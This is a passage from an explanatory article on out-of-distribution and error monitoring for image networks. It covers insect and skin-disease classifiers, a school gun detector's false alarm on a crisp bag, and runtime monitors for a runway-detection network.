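|---|---|---|---|
| Known species only | 92.9% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| With auxiliary species, simplest version | 94.9% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
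| CUBE | 95.8% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| CUBE with location | 96.0% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

Local moths were the hardest group every time. Most of the improvement came from the simplest use of auxiliary species, which lowers the probability of the known species they resemble. The photo's location helped most with moths from elsewhere and hardly at all with local ones. These high figures also depend on suitable auxiliary species. If a known moth's closest unseen relative resembles none of them, the method does little to prevent confusion between the two.

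### Answering "some kind of ladybird"

An unseen species often belongs to a family that has other species in the training set, and naming the family is more useful than rejecting the picture. The simplest way to identify the family is to add up the probabilities of the species in each one. Suppose a classifier gives the following output for a ladybird species missing from its training set.

| Species | Probability | Family | Total |
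|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-spot ladybird | 50% | Ladybirds | 95% |
| Two-spot ladybird | 45% | | |
| Violet ground beetle | 5% | Ground beetles | 5% |

If the system gives the most specific answer with a probability of at least 90%, it will answer "some kind of ladybird", which is correct. Requiring 90% confidence in the species would mean rejecting the picture and losing that information. For a species that nobody has described yet, the family or genus may be the best possible answer.

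*ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) develops this idea into a full method. It combines networks trained to classify at different levels, such as species and family, in one probabilistic model. The method is meant to give a known class its exact name and to place an unseen one at the correct branching point in the tree.

Adding up probabilities helps only when the network spreads probability across related species. If it gives the new ladybird 95% for "seven-spot", the system will still confidently misidentify it as that species. The family can be wrong too, because a species tree groups species by descent, not looks. Many hoverflies have the yellow and black stripes of a wasp, so a classifier trained on wasps but not hoverflies could confidently place one in the wrong order of insects.

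### Rare skin diseases

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used a hierarchy with only two branches, common and rare. The data came from 14,427 cases at 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Each case had up to six ordinary photographs and a diagnosis from several dermatologists. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases, such as acne and eczema, were the known classes. The other 199 were too rare to learn individually, and some had only one case.

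Rare skin conditions are still useful as training examples of uncommon disease. Guha Roy and colleagues used 68 of them for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for testing, with no condition or patient in more than one group. The test therefore measured whether a network that had seen some rare conditions could recognise others as rare.

The network has 94 outputs, one for each of the 26 common conditions and one for each of the 68 rare conditions in training. Its loss has two parts:

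$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(g \mid x)$$

The first part rewards the network for naming the exact condition $y$, and the second for choosing the right group $g$, common or rare. A group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its conditions. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. At run time, the suspicion score is the total probability of the 68 rare outputs. An unseen rash might get 36% for eczema and 8% for each of eight rare conditions. Eczema is the most likely single answer, but the suspicion score is 64%.

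The table compares versions of the same pretrained network, except for the last row, which combines five networks. "Accuracy" is the share of common conditions that the network labels correctly.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.1% | 90.4% | 69.1% |
| MSP | 72.1% | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure with MSP | 72.9% | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| One extra class for all rare conditions | 75.6% | 72.3% | 72.8% |
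| 68 rare classes, $\lambda = 0$ | 78.3% | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| 68 rare classes, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 79.4% | 65.9% | 74.0% |
| 68 rare classes, $\lambda = 1$ | 71.3% | 80.7% | 50.5% |
| Five networks, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 83.0% | 61.4% | 76.3% |

Giving each rare condition its own output helped more than the new second part of the loss. With separate outputs, the network can learn what each disease looks like instead of grouping hundreds of unrelated diseases into one class. Too much weight on the second part was harmful, because training then favored separating common conditions from rare ones over diagnosing the specific condition. Even with a weight of 0.1, the method was two to five points less accurate than a single extra class on three of four kinds of pretrained network.

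Mahalanobis distance performed poorly on the long-tailed data. Using it requires estimating how 512 features vary together, and Guha Roy and colleagues suspect that some conditions had too few cases for that.

Training on a larger number of rare diseases also helped. The AUROC rose from 73.1% with 17 diseases to 77.4% with 34, 78.7% with 51 and 79.4% with all 68. The researchers expect further gains from adding more, although each increase helped less than the one before. The five-network combination, chosen from 40 candidates, mixed networks pretrained on everyday photographs with others pretrained on skin pictures. It did better than five networks of the same kind, which reached at most 81.6%.

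Even the five-network combination is a poor medical safeguard, with an FPR95 of 61.4%. It did better on rare conditions that can cause permanent harm or death if untreated, with an AUROC of 89.2%, but the test included only 64 such cases.

### What each kind of error costs

Guha Roy and colleagues also assigned a cost to each outcome, which a dermatologist checked.

| True condition | System names a common condition | System declines to answer |
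|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 if correct, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Rare | 1 | 0 |

Declining to name a common condition carries half the penalty of a wrong answer, because the patient can still seek advice elsewhere. The combination of five networks had its lowest total penalty when it caught 92% of the rare cases.

That optimum depends on how common rare diseases are. They make up 44% of the test cases, but only about 20% of the original collection. With 44% rare cases and an accuracy of 76%, a system that always answers has an average penalty of about 0.57 per case, compared with 0.28 for one that never answers. With 20% rare cases, the penalties are 0.39 and 0.40. A system whose threshold suits the test set would therefore decline to answer too often in a clinic with fewer rare diseases.

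The scoring also gives every missed rare disease the same penalty of 1, whether it is a harmless rash or a life-threatening condition, although the study had sorted the diseases by risk. In cancer diagnosis, the difference in harm could be enormous. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, a study of tumour classification from chemical marks on DNA, calls a confident prediction for a tumour type outside the training data "a particularly dangerous failure mode".

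Failing to flag an unfamiliar species in a species app usually does much less harm than missing an unfamiliar skin disease. The user gets a wrong name, which an expert may correct later, though a record of a rare or new species could be lost. In plankton monitoring, a single missed organism hardly matters, but thousands assigned to the same species can suggest a bloom that isn't there. False alarms do comparable damage, since every copepod wrongly rejected as unfamiliar lowers the copepod count. A doctor might accept many false alarms to catch one dangerous disease, but in a plankton survey the totals need to stay about right despite both kinds of error.

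### Later medical results

Detecting unseen skin diseases remained hard in 2025. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines images with text and generates artificial examples of unfamiliar classes for training. On Skin40, a skin disease dataset, the full method reached an AUROC of 73.3% and an FPR95 of 74.5%. Removing its three new components lowered the AUROC to 70.3%. The full method's AUROC was higher on ISIC-4, a set of skin lesion images (85.7%), and on NCT-CRC, a set of bowel tissue images (91.0%).

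The Skin40 figure is close to the 72.1% that softmax confidence reached in the 2021 study. This suggests that newer image-text models have not solved the problem, though it doesn't prove a lack of progress, because the diseases and pictures differ. Results also vary so much between the three collections that one medical result is a poor guide to another.

Pretraining also matters in pathology. *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection* describes a network that classifies tissue slides and estimates how typical each one is of its training data. The network detected both near-OOD and far-OOD slides better than earlier methods of its type, and the experiments showed that it was important to take features from a large pretrained model. *MARVEL* (2026) continues work on the long tail.

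### When experimenters choose the novelties

In all these tests, somebody had already named and collected examples of most of the "unseen" classes. The plankton categories came from an annotated collection, and dermatologists had diagnosed every rare skin disease. Guha Roy and colleagues also removed cases with more than one condition or main diagnosis, which a clinic can't do. Classes that experts can name and separate cleanly may be easier to detect than those they overlook or disagree about.

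Guha Roy and colleagues note that their test may underestimate performance in practice. The test excluded the 68 rare conditions used in training, which was right for measuring performance on new diseases, but real patients will sometimes have one of those conditions.

In a harder test, Tan and colleagues also ran CUBE on pictures of unseen insects from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, which came from a different source. The AUROC was 96.1%, about the same as for local moths in the main test. But the average precision, which summarizes the share of alarms that are correct across thresholds, was only 38.8%. The two figures can differ this much only if unseen insects are a small minority of the test pictures, as they may well be in the field. Adding location, which had helped in the main test, lowered the average precision to 36.0%.

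Open-Insect also includes a test set of species that are probably new to science, according to *TerraIncognita*. These specimens are the closest available substitute for a real discovery, because nobody could have chosen them for being easy to tell apart from a named relative. For the other benchmarks, the order of difficulty is likely to generalize better than the percentages. Foreign vertebrates were harder to detect than furniture, and local moths were harder than beetles. How many unseen species a particular detector will miss depends on which ones turn up, how often they do, and whether its training examples included anything like them.

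## A school gun detector and a bag of crisps

Experimenters chose which unfamiliar classes a network would meet in the tests on species and skin diseases, but nobody makes that choice for a deployed system. On 20 October 2025, software connected to the security cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's bag of crisps as a possible gun. School safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but police came anyway and pointed their guns at the student.

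### From the alert to the handcuffs

The software, Gun Detect, comes from Omnilert, a security company in Virginia. It searches images from existing cameras for people and the objects around them. The school district began using it in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by spring 2024. The district put the number of cameras at over 7,000, but Maryland's Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog that investigated the incident, put it at 9,500.

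People review each alert twice before anyone should call the police. When the software's score for an object reaches a set threshold, Omnilert's staff look at the picture and decide whether to forward it, according to Matthews's Newsweek article *What is Omnilalert?* (2026). The district's safety office then validates or cancels the alert, and notifies the police only if the alert is validated. Other administrators receive alerts and cancellations only to keep them informed, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

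That evening Taki Allen, 16, was eating Doritos with friends while they waited for a ride home from football practice. The district published the following times, which fit the students' later account.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert to the district |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
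| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police later released body camera footage that shows officers ordering several people to the ground, then handcuffing and searching Allen (WMAR-2 News, *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*). The officers found no weapon.

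### What the lawsuit alleges

On 17 November 2026, Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. They say officers handcuffed and searched all four. According to the complaint, at least six police cars and eight officers came (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). The four also allege that school officials knew the system regularly raised false alerts, and that the district had no adequate procedures for handling such alerts.

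The widely repeated figure of 90% also comes from the complaint. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), a press release from the civil rights organisation that represents the students, says the software allegedly reported a 90% probability of a gun to the school. No court has ruled on any of these claims. The students want damages and an order barring the district from using Omnilert or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. The district stands by the system, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

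### Whether the bag looked like a gun

Omnilert has not released the picture, citing its privacy policy, and those who saw it disagree about what it looks like. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it made it resemble a gun, and that most people would still see a gun. Police showed the picture to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of crisps. In the body-camera footage, several officers concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon.

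The Inspector General's report instead attributed the alert to the way Allen moved and held his hand, and stated that the software had not detected a crisp bag as a threat. The Baltimore Banner quotes the investigators' description of an "unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers", which Allen held at an angle near his hip or pocket. Matthews adds that the object's reflections contributed. These explanations are compatible, since a shiny object protruding from a fist at hip height resembles a pistol in several ways. Finding out how much each contributed would require running the picture through the software again with the bag or the hand masked.

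The Inspector General found no evidence of racial bias, because the software detects objects and does not use race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes race played a part. A detector that never receives race as an input can still raise more false alarms for one group, for example if its training pictures showed that group with guns more often. Settling the question would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups.

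Tsui and Sottile reported in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that Omnilert expressed regret but said "the process functioned as intended". The superintendent said that the program "did what it was supposed to do". This is a fair description of a system designed to pass doubtful pictures to people, but it doesn't settle whether the software should have flagged this picture as doubtful, or explain how a cancelled alert led to an armed response.

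### How a detector can report nothing

Unlike the classifiers in the earlier cases, which must choose a known class for every picture, an object detector searches a picture for things of particular kinds. It examines many regions, gives each one a score, and reports only the regions whose score passes a threshold. If none does, it reports nothing. Omnilert hasn't explained in its comments on the incident how its software calculates a score, but a typical detector for a single class uses

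$$p(\text{gun} \mid r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_r}}$$

where $z_r$ is the raw score for region $r$. A raw score of 2.2 gives 90%. This is the two-class softmax formula from the cat-dog example, with "no gun here" as the second class.

So a gun detector, unlike the cat-dog network shown a fox, can respond correctly to a bag of crisps by giving it a low score, without needing a class for crisp bags. Developers train it with the gun-free parts of pictures as negative examples, so it learns to give low scores to hands, phones and bags like those in the training pictures.

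No threshold can separate a look-alike from every real gun if the look-alike scores higher than some of them. Suppose a phone scores 20%, a half-hidden pistol 80%, a glinting crisp bag 90% and a pistol in plain view 98%. With a threshold of 75%, the detector reports both pistols and the bag. Raising the threshold to 95% removes the false alarm, but the detector then misses the half-hidden pistol.

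In January 2025, Omnilert's system failed to detect the handgun that a student used in a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school. Officials there blamed the position of the cameras, according to Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*. A lower threshold would not have helped if no camera had a clear view, but the risk of missing a gun is why a school might prefer a low one.

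The Kenwood case only partly fits the near-neighbour pattern. Donuts resemble bagels in most pictures, but most crisp bags look nothing like guns. This one looked like a gun because of how Allen held it and how it caught the light. A list of look-alike objects would probably have left it out, so developers would need examples of ordinary things in gun-like poses.

The kind of error also depends on the training data. If the negative examples contained no shiny packets in people's hands, the bag was new to the detector, which had never learned to score such objects low. The extra "none of these" class that Li and colleagues tested failed in the same way, because it covered only things similar to its examples. If the training data did contain many such packets, the alert was an ordinary mistake on a familiar kind of object, and a novelty test would have found little that was new. Omnilert has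 not said in its statements about the incident which objects its training pictures contained.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if it examines enough pictures and real guns are rare. The following example uses assumed rates, not Omnilert's figures.

Suppose each of 7,000 cameras supplies one image per second for ten hours a day, which makes 252 million images. If the software wrongly flags one image in a million, it flags 252 a day by mistake. Suppose also that a real gun is visible on one camera for ten seconds every 100 days, and that the software flags nine of those ten images. Over the 100 days it then flags 9 images correctly and about 25,200 wrongly. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged image shows a gun:

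$$p(\text{gun} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Here $s$ is the share of gun images that the software flags (0.9), $f$ is the share of other images that it flags (one in a million), and $\pi$ is the share of all images that show a gun (10 in 25.2 billion). The chance that a flagged image shows a gun is then about 1 in 2,800. Cutting the false alarm rate $f$ to a hundredth raises that chance to only 3.4%. For half of the flagged images to show a gun, the software could raise no more than about one false alarm per 2.8 billion images.

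The Inspector General found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than 1 in 2,500 flagged objects required a call to the police.

The lawsuit claims, citing the Inspector General's report, that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. This overstates the finding, because an alert can correctly identify a gun, or a good replica of one, that threatens nobody. Omnilert says the causes of dismissed alerts include cadets in military training programmes, police officers, stage props and a game called Senior Assassin. The software is right to flag a police officer's pistol as a gun, but a camera image alone can't establish that the person is allowed to carry it.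 The published percentages don't separate these alerts from mistakes like the crisp bag, so they don't measure how often the software confuses objects.

On its website, Omnilert also quotes the Inspector General as saying in a radio interview that the system "works 100% of the time". Reviewers dismissed about 96% of alerts, so the figure can hardly refer to accuracy.

The rarity of guns also affects what a 90% score would mean, if the software gave one. Suppose the score is accurate on a test collection in which half the objects are guns. Among objects scoring 90% there, nine are guns for every one that isn't. If only one in 1,000 of the objects the software examines in a school is a gun, the same score gives odds of 9 to 999 that the object is a gun, or a probability of about 0.9%. Anyone who took the 90% at face value would overestimate the probability of a gun about a hundredfold, even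 if the software performed as well as it did in the test.

In November 2026, *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that Hempfield Area High School had switched off a system that looks for concealed weapons using Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras. It kept flagging binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. A water bottle can evidently disturb radio waves in a similar way to a gun, even though the two don't look alike, so which objects resemble a gun depends on the sensor. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy. If that meant wrongly flagging 5% of unarmed students, a school of 1,000 would have had 50 false alarms every morning. CurvePoint, the maker, said the school was a test site, not an operational deployment.

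### The reviews and the cancellation

The two human reviews at Kenwood reached opposite conclusions. Omnilert's staff forwarded the picture within seconds because, the company said, it closely resembled someone holding a gun. The district's reviewers cancelled the alert a minute or two later. Omnilert had sent them a short video as well as the picture, and video can clear up ambiguities in a single frame.

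The vendor's reviewers had good reason to pass on doubtful alerts, since dismissing a real gun could lead to deaths, while the district could still cancel a false alert. Such a review removes only the obvious false alarms. But Omnilert described the picture as "verified", which could suggest to a principal that someone had confirmed a gun.

The district's review correctly cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal contacted the school's police officer, but the principal did not see the cancellation in time. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The Inspector General found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the message announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed it only after talking to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

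A district spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol, and later clarified that administrators should contact the central safety office directly. The district says it trained administrators in person before activating the system, but the Inspector General could not confirm this because the district provided no attendance records.

Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Extra reviewers reduce false responses if all of them must agree before anyone sends police, but increase false responses if any one of them can set off a response. If each of 15 recipients independently has a 1% chance of acting on an alert that someone else has cancelled, the chance that at least one of them does so is $1 - 0.99^{15}$, or about 14%.

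Principals also get much less practice reviewing alerts than central staff. In the illustrative example, 252 false flags a day would leave about ten after Omnilert's staff dismissed 96% of them. The safety office would review all ten each day, but with 165 schools, each principal would see one about every three school weeks. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same system and sends alerts only to its security team. Its head of school safety told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that the district had had no false positives. The official also described contacting the parents of children who had been playing with toy weapons, so the district apparently doesn't count toys as false positives.

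The Inspector General recommended that Baltimore County review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and retrained its administrators in November 2025. Better handling of cancellations does not prevent false alerts. Hoodline (2025) reported that an Omnilert alert that same month brought police to Parkville High School, in the same district, where a search found no weapon.

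### What an automatic monitor could have added

A runtime monitor could have checked the software's output before any person saw it. A monitor that only thresholded the score would have accepted the bag as a gun at the alleged 90%, unless its threshold was higher. One that compared the object's features with those of real guns might have rejected it, but only if the network represented the bag differently from a gun. The hand position and reflections that raised the score could also have made the bag's features resemble a gun's.

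Checking several frames seems more promising, because a bag changes shape as someone eats from it. If the bag scored 90% in one frame and 20% in the next nine, the average would be 27%. But the average would also be low for a pistol that was visible for only a moment. A monitor could therefore keep such an alert, mark it as uncertain and send the video to a reviewer. The Kenwood picture got past a trained human reviewer, so it would have been a hard test for any automatic check.

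Simpler automation could have sent the cancellation to everyone who had the alert. The students' lawyers recommend on their case page, *Omnilert*, that the police dispatch system log every cancellation automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. They also want dispatchers to tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. The alert's web link could display the cancellation across the picture, where zooming in would not hide it. None of these changes requires software that can tell a crisp bag from a gun. With automatic logging, the cancellation would have been in the dispatch system by 7:06, and the precinct would have found it when the school's police officer called after 7:17.

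## Runway detection: monitoring for errors instead of novelty

Several people could have stopped the Kenwood alert before the police arrived. A system that guides an aircraft during landing leaves much less time for human review, so it has to rely more on automatic monitors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The landing system works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears, so failing to detect the runway or misplacing it is dangerous.

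### Conditions, novelty and errors

An operating-condition monitor checks that the system is working in the conditions its designers specified, which engineers call the operational design domain. The idea comes from automated driving, where the conditions might include certain roads, speeds and weather. A novelty monitor checks that the input resembles the training data. An error monitor checks for signs that the network's answer is wrong. Dario and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope monitoring, because a network's scope is the set of inputs it gets right.

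They also classify monitors by the information used. A novelty monitor in their scheme may examine only the input, and any monitor that uses the network's features or outputs is an error monitor. An unusual value in a hidden layer can come from an unfamiliar picture or from the network processing a familiar one incorrectly, and the monitor can't distinguish the two cases. Softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance and box monitors would therefore all count as error monitors, although most of their inventors presented them as novelty detectors.

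This leaves few novelty monitors that could detect a new class. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that detecting one from the picture alone requires a method complex enough to interpret the picture. That method would probably be a second network, which may confuse the same classes as the first.

### The landing experiment

The researchers detected runways with YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector that they adapted to synthetic pictures from Google Earth Studio. Their specification required a marked runway in full view, daylight and clear weather. The aircraft also had to be inside an approach cone, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a path sloping down at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side. The specification also limited its roll, pitch and yaw. Of the 12,212 training pictures, 64% fell inside the cone. The researchers discarded the rest, which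 left 6,410 pictures of 22 runways for training and 1,458 pictures of five others for validation.

| Monitor | Information it uses | When it rejects a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | the aircraft's position and attitude | any of six values is outside the cone |
| Novelty | the picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges | any of the four is extreme compared with the training pictures |
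| Error | the network's last-layer values for each runway it reports | the values fall outside boxes built from correct detections |

The operating-condition and novelty monitors run before the network. The error monitor runs after it and is a version of the box monitor that Henzinger and colleagues tested on images of digits and clothing.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 new runways, with one runway in each. The researchers counted a detection as correct if the predicted rectangle $A$ and the true rectangle $B$ overlapped enough:

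$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \geq 0.7$$

Under this strict rule, a rectangle of the right size that sits a fifth of its width too far to the left has an IoU of 0.67 and counts as wrong. A single missed or false detection made the network's answer for the whole picture count as wrong.

### Counting safety and availability

Instead of AUROC, the study used three measures that describe what happens to the whole system. Let $f(x_i)$ be the network's answer to picture $i$, $y_i$ the right answer, and $m(x_i)$ the monitor's verdict, with 1 for rejection and 0 for acceptance. Over $n$ pictures,

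$$\mathrm{SG} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i)\neq y_i,\ m(x_i)=1\}$$

$$\mathrm{RH} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i)\neq y_i,\ m(x_i)=0\}$$

$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i)= y_i,\ m(x_i)=1\}$$

where # means "the number of". Safety gain (SG) is the share of pictures on which the monitor catches an error, residual hazard (RH) the share on which it misses one, and availability cost (AC) the share on which it throws away a correct answer. SG and RH add up to the network's error rate. The table gives the results per 1,000 pictures.

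| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 | 22% |
| Novelty | 41 | 161 | 150 | 21% |
| Error | 40 | 162 | 66 | 38% |
| Operating conditions and error | 74 | 127 | 203 | 27% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 24% |

The three monitors together caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 408 of every 1,000 pictures. Rejecting 408 pictures at random would have caught 82 errors, only 15 fewer. Only the error monitor clearly did better than chance. About 20% of all the network's answers were wrong, and the share was hardly higher among the answers rejected by the operating-condition monitor (22%) and the novelty monitor (21%).

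The three monitors' separate gains add up to 127, but the combination caught 97. Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement each other because the combined gain nearly matches the sum. However, three monitors whose catches overlapped purely by chance would have caught about 102, so this result isn't evidence that each monitor specialises in its own type of error.

The measured loss of availability also depends partly on how it is counted. The test set included pictures taken outside the approach cone, where nobody should be relying on the system. Rejecting such a picture follows the specification, but it counts as lost availability whenever the network finds the runway. Even so, the researchers conclude that their monitors leave too little availability for use in safety-critical systems.

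### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, they altered the test pictures with five kinds of corruption, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the operating-condition monitor had nothing to detect. The table shows four of the fifteen cases, again per 1,000 pictures.

| Corruption | Network errors | Novelty monitor: errors caught / correct answers rejected | Error monitor: errors caught / correct answers rejected |
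|---|---|---|---|
| Medium fog | 261 | 199 / 587 | 57 / 86 |
| Medium frosted blur | 386 | 60 / 134 | 62 / 108 |
| Medium defocus blur | 421 | 421 / 579 | 94 / 116 |
| Strong noise | 816 | 816 / 184 | 47 / 85 |

The novelty monitor caught every error under defocus blur and strong noise because it rejected every picture. That is reasonable when the network is wrong four times in five, but in medium fog the network was still right on 74% of pictures, and the monitor rejected 79% of all pictures. Frosted blur nearly doubled the network's errors but apparently changed the four picture properties too little to trigger the monitor.

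Under strong noise, the error monitor did worse than random rejection. The network was wrong on 82% of all pictures, but on only 36% of those the monitor rejected. Dario and colleagues explain that an error monitor depends on the network's internal values, so whatever disturbs the network can disturb the monitor too. Another, simpler reason may be that the monitor checks the values behind each runway the network reports, so it may have nothing to check if the network reports none.

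Neither experiment included an unseen class. For a runway detector, an unseen class close to runways might be taxiways or straight roads. A taxiway has much the same brightness, saturation, entropy and edges as a runway, so the novelty monitor would probably accept it. The error monitor would also accept it if the taxiway's values fell inside a runway box.

The operating-condition monitor might do better because it uses another sensor. Suppose an aircraft lines up by mistake with a taxiway that runs parallel to the runway, 150 metres away. At three nautical miles out, the aircraft is less than 2 degrees off the runway's centreline, which the cone allows. At about 1.2 nautical miles, the angle passes 4 degrees and the monitor raises an alarm, no matter how much the taxiway looks like a runway.

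### Novelty as a stand-in for error

The idea of monitoring for errors comes from an earlier paper with some of the same authors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a runtime monitor is meant to stop wrong answers, and that novelty is only a rough proxy for them because networks get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong.

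They illustrate the first problem by brightening CIFAR-10 pictures. A ResNet-34 classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness increased. There is no obvious brightness at which the pictures become out-of-distribution. If a monitor rejected the first brightened set as novel, it would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

To measure how good the proxy could be, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector, which they could do because they knew which test set each picture came from. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photos of house numbers as known data, and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three contained unseen classes, three contained known classes with changes such as blur, and three contained adversarial pictures, which an attacker has altered almost invisibly to fool the network. With two types of network, this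 made 54 scenarios.

In the 18 scenarios with unseen classes, the perfect detector never rejected a correct answer. But in most of these scenarios it missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all on pictures of known classes. On altered and adversarial pictures it missed more, and it also rejected many correct answers.

The 7% depends heavily on how many pictures of unseen classes the test contains. Suppose a network with 93.7% accuracy on known classes receives 10,000 pictures of those classes and 10,000 of unseen ones. It makes 630 errors on the first group and 10,000 on the second, so a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of all errors. With only 100 pictures of unseen classes, the same detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. When new classes are rare, most errors occur on known classes, and even a perfect novelty detector misses them.

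Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, scoring each on how well it detected unfamiliar inputs and how well it detected the network's errors, and the two rankings differed. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out as much at detecting unfamiliar inputs. A developer who chose a monitor by its published novelty score could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

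They also measured the benefit of building box monitors only from pictures the network classifies correctly, as Henzinger and colleagues did. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, and these tended to lie far from the rest of their class, so including them made the boxes much larger. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while about 68% of alarms were correct either way.

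### A thousand inputs scored two ways

A made-up example shows where the two goals differ. A classifier receives 1,000 inputs. One monitor flags exactly those that look unlike the training data, and another flags exactly those the classifier gets wrong.

| Inputs | Number | Network's answer | Novelty monitor | Error monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known class, familiar look | 800 | right | accepts | accepts |
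| Known class, familiar look | 50 | wrong | accepts | rejects |
| Known class, unfamiliar look | 80 | right | rejects | accepts |
| Known class, unfamiliar look | 20 | wrong | rejects | rejects |
| Unseen class | 50 | wrong | rejects | rejects |

There are 150 unfamiliar inputs and 120 wrong answers. The novelty monitor flags all the unfamiliar inputs and no familiar ones. It catches 70 of the 120 errors, a safety gain of 0.07, and misses 50, a residual hazard of 0.05. It also rejects 80 correct answers, an availability cost of 0.08. The error monitor flags all the wrong answers and no correct ones, but when scored on novelty, it finds only 70 of the 150 unfamiliar inputs and raises 50 false alarms on familiar ones.

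Both monitors reject the 50 inputs from unseen classes, which are novel and which the network must get wrong because it has no correct label for them. The monitors differ only on known classes, where the novelty monitor accepts the 50 familiar inputs that the network gets wrong and rejects the 80 unfamiliar ones that the network gets right. Zhang and colleagues would count only new classes as novel. A perfect monitor of that kind would reject only the 50 inputs from unseen classes, so it would raise no false alarms but would miss the 70 errors on known classes.

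Monitoring for errors instead of novelty therefore changes little for near-neighbour classes. Suppose the 50 unseen inputs are dogs whose features lie among those of the cats, and both monitors accept the same 45 of them. The novelty monitor's detection rate drops from 100% to 70%, and the error monitor's from 100% to 63%. Relabelling those 45 dogs as errors gives neither monitor any new information for detecting them.

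An object detector doesn't always make an error when it is shown an unseen class. A runway detector is correct if it reports nothing in a picture of a taxiway, just as a gun detector would have been correct to ignore the bag of crisps. An error monitor should accept that output, whereas a novelty monitor might still reject the picture.

### Reasons to look for novelty anyway

One of the runway results is a counterpoint to Guérin and colleagues. The error monitor was the best of the three on ordinary pictures but caught few of the errors on corrupted ones, where the novelty monitor usually caught far more. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal inputs first and using the error monitor for the subtler cases. They accept the extra false alarms because such corruption is rare. That rarity is less reassuring for a flight that does meet fog, since the fog may last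 for the whole approach.

They also appeal to precaution. A correct answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck, and tests done before deployment give little evidence of how often the system will be right on such inputs. A pilot may reasonably prefer a system that stops answering outside its tested conditions to one that continues and is usually right.

In other settings, novelty matters whether or not the network makes a mistake. A biologist wants to know about a possible new species, and an engineer wants to know when incoming pictures have drifted from the training data, even if accuracy hasn't fallen yet.

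Guérin and colleagues partly answer this by recommending that researchers include unfamiliar inputs in their tests and count the errors on them. This covers the kinds of novelty that a tester thinks of. Precaution remains a good argument for the kinds nobody anticipated, but it helps only if the monitor can recognise the input as unfamiliar, which is more likely with fog than with a taxiway.

### Monitors that learn from mistakes

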